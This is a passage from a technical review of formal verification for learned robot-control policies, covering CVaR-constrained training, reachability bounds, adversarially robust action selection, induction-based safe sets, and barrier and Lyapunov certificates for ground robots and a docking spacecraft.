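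Widening the bound further leaves fewer decisions stable, because a bigger box contains more situations that require different actions. It also makes the calculation less precise, because the linear limits that verifiers place on each nonlinear unit get looser as the unit's input range grows.

### Training against rare bad episodes

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of check with a training method meant to make policies easier to verify. The system, VIA, has a policy that steers a simulated TurtleBot3 around eight cylinders in a 10 m by 10 m arena. The policy's inputs include 20 lidar distances, the distance and angle to the target, and the robot's previous action. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

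The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within 0.5 m of an obstacle, and an episode ends as a collision if the robot comes within 0.4 m of one. A limit on the average cost per episode, like the one in the colonoscopy study, can allow rare episodes with very high costs. Suppose one policy has no cost in 19 episodes and a cost of 60 in the twentieth, while another has a cost of 5 in every episode. The first has the lower average, 3 against 5, but the cost of its worst episode is 12 times as high.

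VIA instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share of episodes. For a confidence level α and an episode cost *C*, the definition is

CVaR = the minimum over *u* of *u* + E[max(*C* − *u*, 0)] / (1 − α)

and the best *u* is the α-quantile of the cost. He and colleagues set α to 0.9, so CVaR covers the worst tenth of episodes. In the example, the worst tenth is two episodes out of 20, and CVaR is 30 for the first policy and 5 for the second. Their limit is 10, so only the second would pass.

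The training program keeps a running estimate of *u*. After each round of 70 episodes, the estimate rises if the cost reached it in more than a tenth of the episodes, and falls if it did so in fewer. Each episode starts with a budget of *u*, which shrinks when the robot incurs a cost. The policy receives the remaining budget as an extra input. Without this input, the training program would lack the information to determine whether another close pass would push the episode into the worst tenth. A separate network predicts the distribution of the cost still to come, and the program penalizes the policy for the part above the remaining budget.

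As in the colonoscopy study, training adjusts the penalty's multiplier, raising it when *u* plus the average episode cost exceeds 10 and lowering it otherwise. He and colleagues chose this signal because their cost network learns partly from old episodes, which makes it less reliable for measuring the current policy. But the signal can miss the disasters that CVaR is supposed to detect. For the first policy above, *u* stays near 0 and the average is 3, so the multiplier would fall even though CVaR is three times the limit. He and colleagues report average costs for the finished policies but not CVaR, so their results don't show whether VIA met its constraint.

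### Bounding the speeds the policy can choose

After training, He and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs with POLAR, a program that uses Taylor models (polynomials with error intervals), as in the racing-car proofs. Each input starts as the actual reading plus 0.01 · *z*, where *z* can be anything from −1 to 1. The weighted sums in each layer add no new error, but the activation functions do, because POLAR approximates them with Bernstein polynomials built from each function's values at evenly spaced points.

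For example, suppose the sum entering a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3. The ReLU's values at −1, 1 and 3 are 0, 1 and 3, which give the polynomial 2*t* + *t*², where *t* = (sum + 1)/4. This polynomial is never below the ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.5625, when the sum is zero. The Taylor model has to include that gap in its error interval, which carries over to the next layer.

*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses polynomials only for ReLU units whose input sum could be positive or negative, because the others are already linear. VIA does the same. In a test with 500 samples, this cut the average computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and gave tighter bounds.

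He and colleagues still had to keep the network small, because the error intervals grow as they pass through it. They used hidden layers of 26 units for VIA and all the methods they compared it with. On a server processor with ten threads, POLAR took 2.5 seconds per reading, or about 3.8 minutes per journey. That is far too slow to check each decision as the robot drives, so they checked recorded journeys afterwards.

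The bound of 0.01 is only weakly related to any real sensor. He and colleagues chose it to match the scale of the random noise that their training algorithm adds to actions. If the network reads distances in metres, 0.01 is one centimetre, but some of the racing car's beam readings differed from the model's prediction by more than 5 cm without any reflection.

### The safety rate

POLAR returns a range for the forward speed and a range for the turning speed. He and colleagues take the two ends and the midpoint of each, which gives nine combinations. They simulate the robot's movement under each combination until the next decision and compare the area it sweeps with a map of the obstacles. If all nine movements stay more than 0.4 m from every obstacle, the state counts as safe. The safety rate is the share of states along the recorded journeys that count as safe.

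The bounds on the speeds are proven for every error up to 0.01, but the collision check tests only nine points in the range, and He and colleagues state that it does not prove closed-loop safety. The check also needs a map, which the policy doesn't use.

The sampling probably matters little because the ranges are narrow. On average, the forward speed could vary by 0.019 m/s and the turning speed by 0.087 rad/s. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, that amounts to 2 mm and half a degree per decision. Whether a state counts as safe therefore depends almost entirely on how close the robot already is to an obstacle, and the safety rate measures clearance more than robustness to noise.

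Another gap is that He and colleagues hold the cost budget, one of the policy's inputs, at its starting value *u* during verification. In training, the program updates the budget at every step by subtracting any new cost and dividing the result by 0.99. If the robot incurs no cost, the budget reaches about 2.5 times its starting value after 90 steps. If the running policy updates the budget in the same way, POLAR analyzed inputs that the robot receives only at the start of a journey.

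He and colleagues compared VIA with six other methods, each trained with five random seeds and tested on ten pairs of start and goal.

| Method | What it limits | Reached target | Collided | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| TD7 | nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | – | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
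| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA collided least and had the highest safety rate, although RCPO had a lower average cost. He and colleagues conclude that average cost is not enough to rank policies by safety, and that limiting CVaR makes policies easier to verify. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The other two CVaR methods had safety rates of 95.6 and 94.1 percent, while TD3, with no safety constraint, had the second-highest rate of the seven. VIA's advantage seems to come from its particular version of the constraint or from its other training changes. Its lead over RCPO is also small, since with five seeds and ten pairs, their collision rates of 1.7 and 4 percent correspond to about one and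 two collisions.

The safety rate can also be high in episodes that end in a crash. In VIA's collision episodes, 94.4 percent of the states counted as safe. At 2.5 seconds per state, a 3.8-minute check covers about 90 states, so only about five per episode would have failed. Those failures might give a robot enough warning to brake, but not if checking each state takes 2.5 seconds.

### VIA on a physical robot

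He and colleagues then ran the policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation.

| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached target | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all episodes | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, collision episodes | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Average range of forward speed | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
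| Average range of turning speed | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The physical robot collided in about 40 of the 500 runs, nearly five times the simulated rate, while the safety rate hardly changed. The rise in collisions suggests that the safety rate failed to reflect a large loss of safety, although He and colleagues interpret the steady rate as evidence that the policy kept its verified margins in the real world. They attribute the drop in success to sensor noise and motor delays, among other difficulties. The check can't detect the effect of a delay because it assumes that the robot reaches the chosen speeds immediately.

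Dong and colleagues' study has a related limitation. They used the same bounds for an underwater vehicle that docks in a cage, but carried the uncertainty forward from one move to the next. From some starting positions, the computed region stayed small, and from others it grew until it touched the cage. They ran the real vehicle only from starting positions they had verified as safe, because a crash could have damaged it. These runs therefore don't show how often the vehicle would have crashed from the other positions.

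### Choosing the action with the best worst case

VIA measures robustness but doesn't change the policy's decision. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced an earlier method that uses the bounds to choose the action while the robot is running. A warning that a decision is fragile doesn't help a moving robot much, because the robot still has to act.

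For each action, the CARRL method computes a guaranteed lower limit on a deep Q-network's estimate of future reward over all true states within the error bound of the sensor reading. The robot takes the action with the highest lower limit. Each limit is the minimum, over those states, of a linear function that never exceeds the network's estimate there. This minimum equals the function's value at the reading minus the sum of each input's error bound times the absolute value of its coefficient.

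Suppose CARRL's linear lower bound on the value of going straight is 0.8 at the sensor reading and changes by 3 and 1 per metre with the two coordinates of a nearby pedestrian. The lower bound for veering is 0.7 and changes by 0.5 per metre with each coordinate. An ordinary policy would probably go straight. If each coordinate can be off by up to 0.1 m, the worst-case values are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for going straight and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for veering, so CARRL veers. If the error is at most 0.02 m, they are 0.72 and 0.68, and CARRL goes straight. The choice changes at an error bound of about 0.033 m.

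CARRL also computes an upper limit on the estimated future reward of every action. If the highest upper limit is 1.0 and the chosen action's lower limit is 0.6, the robot gives up at most 0.4 of future reward compared with the best action for the true state. This certificate relies on the network's own estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct after training. A network that overrates a dangerous action could therefore still receive a good certificate.

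### Fewer collisions at the price of caution

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation with one robot and one other moving agent. The robot always drives at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 heading changes of up to 30° either way. Its network has two layers of 64 units. A simulated attacker shifts the robot's measurement of the other agent's position in the direction that makes the worst action look most attractive.

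The unprotected network collided more often as the distortion grew, and collisions fell as Everett and colleagues raised CARRL's error bound. The reward rose with the bound up to about 0.1, then dropped sharply above about 0.2. At a bound of 2.0, the robot kept so far from the other agent that it never reached its goal, even with perfect measurements. Everett and colleagues attribute this excessive caution to the linear limits becoming very loose (in one example, the lowest value they sampled for an action was 0.3, but the certified lower limit was 0.16) and to the cautious robot driving into situations it hadn't encountered in training.

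In the pole-balancing task, the maximum reward is 200, for keeping the pole upright throughout. An attacker that changed the measurements by up to 0.075 cut the unprotected network's reward to 105, and CARRL with a bound of 0.1 restored it to 200. Under this kind of attack, the best bound was close to the attacker's limit. With uniform random noise, it was smaller than the noise limit, because random errors rarely reach the edge of their range in the worst direction.

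Computing the limits took 1.85 milliseconds per decision in the collision task, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for the network alone, so a robot could compute them as it drives. A slower method with more precise limits chose the same action more than 99 percent of the time when the error bound was below 0.1, so the added precision would hardly have changed the robot's behaviour.

Everett and colleagues also tested the robot without sensor error against an agent that steered towards it. Raising the error bound still reduced collisions because it made the robot keep a greater distance. A designer can use the bound as a general setting for caution, but a bound chosen for the best results in simulation isn't based on the sensor's actual error, so the certificate may not cover that error.

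### A parking agent checked at three moments

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a policy that parks an Audi e-tron in the CARLA driving simulator, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. The policy succeeds in 96 percent of attempts. It receives 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals from each of the last five moments, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel.

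They took one recorded input from each of three successful episodes. In the first, the car is between two parked vehicles; in the second, a vehicle is behind it; and in the third, two vehicles are on its left. For each input they defined two dangerous sets of outputs, such as at least 90 percent throttle with the steering at least 75 percent of the way to the left. Marabou returned UNSAT for all six queries.

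These answers establish very little. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying input ranges to future work, so each query apparently covered only one fixed input. Running the network once on that input would have given the same answer. The output sets also have gaps. With a vehicle behind the car, they forbid reversing at 5 to 50 percent throttle and at 75 percent or more, but not at 60 percent.

They then added random noise to the lidar signal and tested 1,000 noisy inputs for each combination of constraint, noise type and noise level. They ran Marabou on each input separately, so the results are sampled failure rates. In the worst case they describe, about 11 percent of the noisy inputs produced strong acceleration to the left between the parked vehicles. For almost every constraint, failures increased with moderate noise, then decreased with heavy noise because the car often stayed still.

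Bellotti and colleagues suggest that heavy collision penalties in training taught the policy to move only when it was safe. They also note that strong noise pushed many readings outside the range the network was trained on. Training did not control the network's output on such readings, so the car's tendency to stop may be luck. A designer who wants the car to stop when its lidar fails should train or program it to do so, and check that behavior separately.

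### Errors that no small box contains

These methods can handle a systematic error if it is small. A lidar that reads 5 mm too long on every beam stays within a bound of 1 cm, because the box includes errors in the same direction on every beam. Large errors are harder to handle, such as the racing car's missing beams, which can make a wall 0.5 m away read as 5 m. A box that included this error would need a bound of 4.5 m on every beam that might fail. Nearly every possible scan would then lie in the same box, and only a policy that hardly used its lidar could pass.

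A large error can be manageable if it has only a few possible forms. Everett and colleagues show this with the video game Pong, where the policy sees images and the attacker shifts the ball down by up to seven pixels. The shift completely changes some pixels, so a box around the image would have to be very large. But the ball has only eight possible positions, so they ran the network on each one and chose the action with the best worst case, which recovered much of the lost reward.

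The same approach could work for one decision of a small lidar policy. There are 21,700 ways to lose at most five of 20 beams, and a computer can quickly run a 26-unit network on all of them. This would show whether the action for one recorded scan stays safe no matter which five or fewer beams fail. It would not cover small errors in the remaining beams, which would need a bound for each of the 21,700 cases.

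Using this approach to choose actions while driving is harder. A 5 m reading may come from an open hallway or from a beam that bounced off a shiny wall, and one scan may not distinguish the two. A robot that always prepared for the worst case might never enter an opening, because any opening could be a wall. Better bounds can't recover information that the sensor didn't capture, so the robot needs another source, such as a second type of sensor.

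Camera images, as in grasping, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) describes a way to avoid bounding the pixels. One part of the system reduces each camera image to a few numbers. Calibration then gives an error radius for those numbers that holds with a certain probability. Training uses all the actions the policy could choose within that radius, and policies trained this way deviated less in their physical actions. The guarantee is probabilistic because of the calibration step. An end-to-end guarantee would need a way to compute, for every position an object might occupy, all the numbers that the camera part could produce.

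## When one safe step implies a safe journey

Most of the proofs so far cover a single decision, but anyone who deploys a robot cares about whole journeys. An argument by induction can connect the two. It needs a safe set, which is a set of situations that meets three conditions:

- the robot starts in the set
- the robot touches nothing in any situation in the set
- from every situation in the set, the action the policy chooses leads to another situation in the set, and the robot hits nothing on the way

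If these conditions hold, the robot is still in the set after its first step, so it is also in the set after its second, and so on. It therefore never collides, however long it drives, and proving this doesn't require calculating its path.

Verifying a single-step property establishes only part of the third condition. It proves that the policy avoids a certain action for certain sensor readings, but not that the readings reveal every danger, that the other actions are harmless, or that the surroundings stay the same. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run, because errors compound.

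### A safe set for the Turtlebot

The three collision properties that Amir and colleagues verify come close enough to a proof about whole journeys to show what such a proof would need, though the paper does not present them as one. A natural safe set contains every position in which no obstacle is within 0.135 m of the lidar. The corners of the base reach about 0.113 m from the centre, so the robot touches nothing in any of these positions.

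The three queries rely on turning being safe, which is true only if the robot has some clearance. If the longer side of the base is taken as its width, a robot could stand with its side 1 cm from a wall, and a 30° turn would swing a corner into it.

The problem does not arise within the safe set. Turning on the spot does not change any obstacle's distance from the lidar, provided the robot turns about the lidar's position. "Nothing within 0.135 m" is a stronger claim than "no collision", but it is easier to prove by induction because each step can assume more about the previous one.

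A forward step, by contrast, moves the robot 5 cm closer to whatever is ahead. The table gives, for a small obstacle in each direction, the distance below which a forward step would bring it inside the 0.135 m circle.

| Direction of the obstacle | Forward step is unsafe below | What the three collision queries check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.185 m | covered if the other six beams read at least 0.2 |
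| 15° to one side | 0.183 m | no beam points there |
| 30° | 0.176 m | covered if the other six beams read at least 0.2 |
| 45° | 0.166 m | no beam points there |
| 60° | 0.153 m | a beam points there, but no query covers it |
| 75° | 0.139 m | no beam points there |
| 80° or more | never | nothing to check |

### Scans that no query covers

The induction needs a proof that the policy never drives forward when an obstacle is closer than these limits. Each of the three queries allows only one beam to read below 0.2, so they leave out more than the close flat walls described earlier. If a bin ahead of the robot makes two neighbouring beams read 0.17, or 0.15 and 0.19, the scan falls outside all three preconditions, so the verifier has not checked it.

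Preconditions that leave the robot an obvious way out work for finding faults, but a safety proof needs preconditions that together cover every dangerous scan, including those with no obvious way out.

The repair is to let the other six beams take any value from 0.135 to 1. A scan with several near beams then satisfies more than one precondition, which is harmless. A boxed-in robot can still meet the requirement, because turning is safe everywhere in the safe set. The volume of each query's region grows by about 60 percent, and two more queries are needed to cover the beams at 60°. The slack margin also has to be zero. Amir and colleagues did not run queries like these, so it is unclear whether either of their two surviving policies would pass.

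### Obstacles between the beams

The beams also have to detect everything in the robot's path. At a distance of 18.5 cm, neighbouring beams are about 9.6 cm apart, and the robot is up to 17.8 cm wide.

Suppose a chair leg 2 cm thick stands 4 cm to the left of the robot's centre line. The front beam always misses it, and the beam 30° to the left misses it until it is 8.9 cm ahead of the lidar. The front of the base hits the leg when it is 7.9 cm ahead, so the beam can detect the leg only in the last 1 cm before the collision. A robot that moves 5 cm at a time will usually cross that 1 cm without taking a reading, so it can drive into the leg while all seven beams read clear. No property of the network could prevent this, because nothing in its input shows that the leg is there.

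More beams would fix this, but detecting every 2 cm object at 18.5 cm would require beams about 6° apart, or 31 across the half-circle instead of seven. A larger network input would make verification slower, so it is probably better to keep seven inputs and set each one to the shortest distance measured in its 30° sector. The Turtlebot's lidar already scans a full circle, so it can supply these distances. The loop queries would keep working because a 30° turn would still shift every sector by exactly one place.

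Each sector would need the limit for the part of it nearest to straight ahead. These limits are 0.185 for the front sector and, moving outward on each side, 0.183, 0.166 and 0.139 for the next three. The policy would also need retraining because it learned from single beams.

### Moving obstacles and imprecise steps

The argument assumes that obstacles stand still. At the older Turtlebot policy's speed of 0.15 metres per second, a 5 cm step takes a third of a second. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers 33 cm in that time, so the forward limit would have to rise from 0.185 to about 0.52 m. Even then, a person could walk into a stationary robot, so no policy can guarantee that nothing ever comes within 0.135 m. The designer has to weaken the claim to something the robot controls, as Thumm and Althoff did for the robot arm by requiring only that it be at rest when a person touches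 it.

The last premise is that the robot does what the model predicts. If the wheels can overshoot by 1 cm, the forward limit becomes 0.195 m, and if the lidar can read 1 cm too long, it becomes 0.205 m. Both corrections are easy but require knowing the largest possible error.

With these repairs, seven single-decision queries would support a proof for any number of steps, in any building where the obstacles stand still and the lidar detects them. Single-step queries also take far less computing than the racing-car proofs, which cover only seven seconds of driving in one hallway.

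### Why the car could not use the same argument

The Turtlebot can always turn on the spot, so every position with enough clearance has a safe action. A racing car at constant throttle has a minimum turning radius of 1.68 m, so if it is heading squarely at a wall 1.5 m away, no steering command can prevent a crash. The safe set has to exclude every state like this, even though the car hasn't crashed yet, and finding the set's edge requires equations for how the car moves.

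Once someone has found such a set, a single-step query can establish safety for the whole journey. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes VerSAILLE, a method that works this way. An engineer first writes a control envelope, which states the actions allowed in each situation, and uses a proof assistant to prove that any controller inside the envelope stays safe forever. VerSAILLE then converts the envelope into a specification for the network, and any network that satisfies it has the same guarantee. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

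Three other methods address the closed loop without a hand-written envelope. They differ in how much the designer must supply and in how they fail.

### Step-by-step reachability

Reachability analysis, the method behind the racing-car proofs, uses the box of possible states before each decision to compute the box after it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the output of a single function that combines the policy with the equations of motion.

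The boxes that bound the robot's possible states tend to grow with each step. Suppose a robot corrects half of its sideways offset at each step, starting from an offset between −1 and 1. After one step, the true offset is between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that bounds the offset and the correction separately, then adds the two ranges, gets −1.5 to 1.5. After five steps, the true range is ±0.03 and the computed one is ±7.6. Everett describes methods that introduce this kind of error by assuming that the network could output its extreme values in every state. Linear bounds that track how the network's output depends on the state avoid most of the error, but networks aren't linear, so some remains at each step and carries into the next.

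For this reason, *Vancomycert* describes closed-loop reachability tools as limited to a finite number of steps. They can prove safety for all time if a computed box ever falls entirely inside the starting box, because all the boxes together then form a safe set and induction covers every later step. The racing-car proof didn't establish this containment.

### k-induction

Ordinary induction can fail because of situations the robot never reaches. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 5 and a wall at 5. Its policy moves it one place forward from positions 0, 1, 2 and 4, and one place back from position 3. A robot that starts at 0 goes to 3 and then alternates between 2 and 3 forever. But if the safe set is "anywhere except 5", the induction fails, because a robot at 4 would hit the wall.

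With k-induction, the verifier considers *k* consecutive situations instead of one. For *k* = 2, it checks that two collision-free positions in a row are always followed by a third. The only dangerous position is 4, and no move leads there, so this check succeeds. The verifier must also check that the first two positions after the start are collision-free. The proof doesn't require anyone to notice beforehand that the robot stays between 0 and 3.

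Checking *k* steps together requires *k* linked copies of the policy in one query. For a robot without a map, the sliding window can link those copies only across steps where the robot turns.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier function like the one in the boat's guard can also prove that a policy needs no correction. Its value must be negative wherever the robot has collided, and every step from a state with a value of zero or more must lead to another such state. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes the states with a value of zero or more as a positive invariant set, meaning that trajectories that start inside it never leave. For the Turtlebot, a suitable function is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.135.

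When nobody can write a formula for the certificate, a second neural network can learn one. The learned certificate may be wrong, so a verifier has to check it over the whole region. Marzari and colleagues note that these methods shift the verification burden without eliminating it.

A Lyapunov function proves that the robot arrives somewhere. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In an example by Li and colleagues, the state *x* has two numbers, each between −2 and 2, and the verifier checks the condition

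*V*(next *x*) − *V*(*x*) + 0.1 · *V*(*x*) < 0.000001

throughout that box. Each step therefore cuts *V* by about a tenth until it is near 0.00001, where the tolerance takes over. Strictly, this proves that the system gets very close to the target and stays there. The condition also covers only states inside the box, so the complete proof has to show that the system doesn't leave it.

Li and colleagues report that older methods, which pass such conditions to general-purpose logic or optimization solvers, scale poorly. Their verifier instead splits the box into pieces and checks tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

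### Docking a spacecraft

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) proved both safety and arrival for a simulated 12 kg spacecraft that moves in two dimensions and has to dock with another. The policy receives the position and velocity and sets the thrust along each axis, up to 1 newton either way. The spacecraft must never exceed a speed limit that depends on its distance from the dock, about 0.22 m/s at ten metres and 0.2 m/s at the dock.

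They first trained networks of several sizes in the ordinary way and ran each from 4,000 random positions within 10 m on each axis.

| Units in each layer | Runs that kept the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
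| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The networks learned to dock easily, but even the larger ones were inconsistent in obeying the speed limit. Checking a complete docking by linking copies of the policy would take at least 50 copies. Mandal and colleagues eventually chose a policy with two layers of 20 units, so 50 copies would contain 2,000 ReLU units. That is about five times as many as in the Turtlebot's 12-step queries, some of which timed out.

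A certificate avoids the copies. Their certificate *V* is a network with two layers of 30 units, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state
- *V* is at least 1.00001 in every unsafe state
- from any state outside the docking area where *V* is at most 1, *V* falls by at least 0.0000001 in the next step

*V* starts at 1 or below and can only fall, so it never reaches the level of an unsafe state. Because *V* has a lowest value, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually enter the docking area. The third condition is the largest query, with one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, or 160 ReLU units in total.

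The guarantee doesn't include a useful deadline. If the lowest value of *V* were −10, the conditions would allow 110 million steps. The required fall in *V* is also small enough for rounding errors in the verifier to matter. Mandal and colleagues trained for a fall of 0.0001 at the sampled points, which leaves some margin for these errors.

They trained the policy and the certificate together. Whenever Marabou found a counterexample, they added nearby points to the training data and trained again, until Marabou found no more or 12 hours had passed. The result is a new policy with its own proof, so the method doesn't certify an existing policy as it stands.

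With the plain method, only one run succeeded, and only for the smallest starting area, a square reaching 1 m from the dock along each axis. Fixing *V* at −10 in the docking area and 1.2 in every unsafe state meant the network only had to learn the values in between. This change led to proofs for squares reaching up to 3 m, and all five runs for the 2 m square succeeded, taking two hours on average.

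Dividing the journey into stages extends the guarantee farther from the dock. The first policy and certificate cover a small area around the dock. The next policy only has to bring the spacecraft into the states that the first certificate covers, and a simple program decides which policy is in control. Five stages covered a square reaching 11 m from the dock, and the training and proofs took a little over nine hours. In the original task, the spacecraft starts up to 150 m away, so this square covers less than 1 percent of the starting area.

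The proof assumes the linearized equations of orbital motion, exact measurements and thrusters that deliver exactly the commanded force.

### What failed on the same task

A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), reports a proof by k-induction and several failed attempts at a proof by reachability. The k-induction proof shows that after some number of steps, either the spacecraft's distance to the dock or its speed has decreased. The speed can't decrease forever, so the spacecraft must eventually start moving towards the dock.

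The check covered positions up to 25 m from the dock along each axis, split into 71 regions. Marabou proved the property in every region, with *k* between 1 and 12. The median region took under two seconds and the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions near the dock were the hardest.

The paper does not prove that the spacecraft arrives, although it presents its argument as a way to verify liveness. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they would also have to prove that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it is moving towards the dock, and they leave this to future work. The argument also holds only if the spacecraft stays inside the region they checked.

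The original policy, with two layers of 256 units, failed in many regions for every *k* they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft drifted steadily away from the dock for many steps before turning round. They shrank the network, changed the reward to favour direct approaches, and removed the speed and the speed limit from the policy's inputs. The new policy flew almost straight to the dock, which made the induction work.

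Their reachability attempts failed in different ways:

- Working forward from the starting states, they could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking area.
- Working backward from the dock, they had difficulty computing a large enough set of earlier states at each step.
- In a third attempt, they divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if the spacecraft could move between them. A proof of arrival needs a graph without cycles, but they kept finding cycles as they made the cells smaller.

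The robot may not be able to follow such a cycle. An arrow from cell A to cell B means that some state in A leads to B, but the state it reaches in B may not be one that leads back to A.

### Ground robots and arms in 2025 and 2026

The spacecraft is a convenient example because four numbers describe its whole state. A certificate is a function of the state, and for a robot without a map, the state includes the shape of the building, which nobody can write as a short list of inputs. The certificate would have to rely on local sensor readings, as in the Turtlebot induction above, or the proof would cover only one known room.

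None of the recent ground-robot studies described earlier gives a complete closed-loop proof. Geng and colleagues compute reachable sets for a car steered by a PID controller, the evidence for the Turtlebot's barrier guard is experimental, and VIA's bounds cover one decision at a time. For robot arms, Thumm and Althoff's shield is still the clearest example of a proof by induction that covers any number of steps.

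Research on the certificates is also relying less on exact equations of motion. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) combines k-induction with learned barrier functions for systems whose equations are unknown. This matters for robots with slipping wheels or soft loads, although any guarantee depends on what can be learned about the system from the data.

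### Why arrival is harder to prove than safety

The docking policies learned to arrive more reliably than to obey the speed limit, but arrival is usually harder to prove. Proving safety requires a set of states that the robot never leaves. Proving arrival also requires a measure of progress that improves by at least a fixed amount, at every step or within every *k* steps, from every state in the set.

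Distance to the target is an unreliable measure of the Turtlebot's progress because it stays the same when the robot turns and increases when the robot goes around a table. A measure that always improves, such as the length of the shortest open path, depends on the layout of the building, information that a robot without a map doesn't have. An obstacle 2 m away doesn't affect the safety of the next 5 cm step, but it may determine whether the robot ever reaches the target.

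The readings also can't show whether a route exists. If somebody closes the only door, no policy will reach the target, so a proof of arrival has to assume an open route and rule out dead ends. Suppose two places in a building produce the same nine inputs, and going forward leads to the target from one but into a dead end from the other. A policy without memory makes the same choice in both, so there may be no such policy that reaches the target from every starting point.

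Some tasks have no final destination. Manganaris and colleagues describe a robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The office rule is a liveness property, which no finite run can prove or disprove, so a verifier must translate it into a state machine that tracks which office comes next and prove that the machine never gets stuck. This multiplies the number of situations to check.

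### Memory, people and other robots

Memory would help with some of these problems. A policy that remembers earlier scans could keep track of a chair leg after it falls between two beams, or recognise a dead end it has already visited. Recurrent networks provide this memory by passing a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each decision to the next.

The hidden state then becomes part of the situation, and the safe set has to specify which hidden states can occur with which readings. The verifier may return impossible counterexamples if the set includes hidden states that no real journey produces. Leaving out possible ones creates a gap in the proof, as may have happened with VIA's fixed cost budget. Marzari and colleagues describe the set of possible hidden states as highly structured and dependent on the policy, and say that finding exactly which of them are unsafe is intractable, even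 for a program that could always identify the possible ones.

Moving obstacles make memory more important. A single lidar scan gives distances but not speeds, so a person standing 0.6 m away and a person walking towards the robot can produce the same reading. A policy without memory has to assume the person is approaching, which makes it very cautious. Adding memory makes the policy harder to verify. Either way, the proof needs a limit on how fast people can move.

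Other robots are harder to allow for, because their movements depend on what the first robot does. Suppose two Turtlebots face each other and each reads 0.20 m to the other's front. Both may drive forward under the original properties, and if they step at the same time, each reads 0.10 m. If one then turns, its corner hits the other, even though both robots satisfied their proven properties throughout. A higher limit would have to allow for both the other robot's step and the corner it swings out when it turns, so the proof about one robot would depend on assumptions about the other. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when separate proofs for each robot are enough to show that the group is safe.

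## What the proofs left out of the physical robot

Every proof about a learned policy describes a mathematical model, so a real robot can crash without contradicting the proof. Shoukry's *CAREER*, a poster for a research project on AI-controlled physical systems, starts from this problem and lists as a goal the "blame analysis" of verified systems that failed. Few studies ran the physical robot, so for most learned robot policies there is little to analyze.

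| Robot and year | Policy network | Guarantee | Model behind it | Physical trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot, 2022 | 2 layers of 16 units | Single-step collision rules, no endless turning on the spot | Exact 30° turns, no model of driving | Policies that failed the check | Collisions and loops also appeared on the robot |
| Racing car, 2020 | 2 layers of 64 or 128 | At least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds | Bicycle model, ideal lidar | Ten verified and two unverified policies | Many crashes in the unmodified hallway, in both groups |
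| Racing car with denoiser, 2023 | 2 layers of 64, plus a 100-unit denoiser | The same 7 seconds with predicted missing beams | Bicycle model, learned lidar faults | Recorded drives only | The denoiser never steered the real car |
| Panda arm, 2021 | 2 layers of 64 in the 2020 version | Violation rates at 12 joint limits | None; inputs on a grid | Safety figures come from the network alone | Safe rate fell late in training |
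| Surgical arm, 2021 | 8 inputs | 9 of 11 workspace limits hold everywhere | Organs stay where the scans placed them | None | Few violating inputs in simulated episodes |
| Arm beside a person, 2022 | Any | Arm is at rest when it touches the person | Human speed limit, exact tracking | None by 2022 | No contact while moving, in simulation |
| Underwater vehicle, 2022 | ReLU layers | Bounded position over several moves | Equations of motion | Only from starting positions verified as safe | No runs from the other positions |
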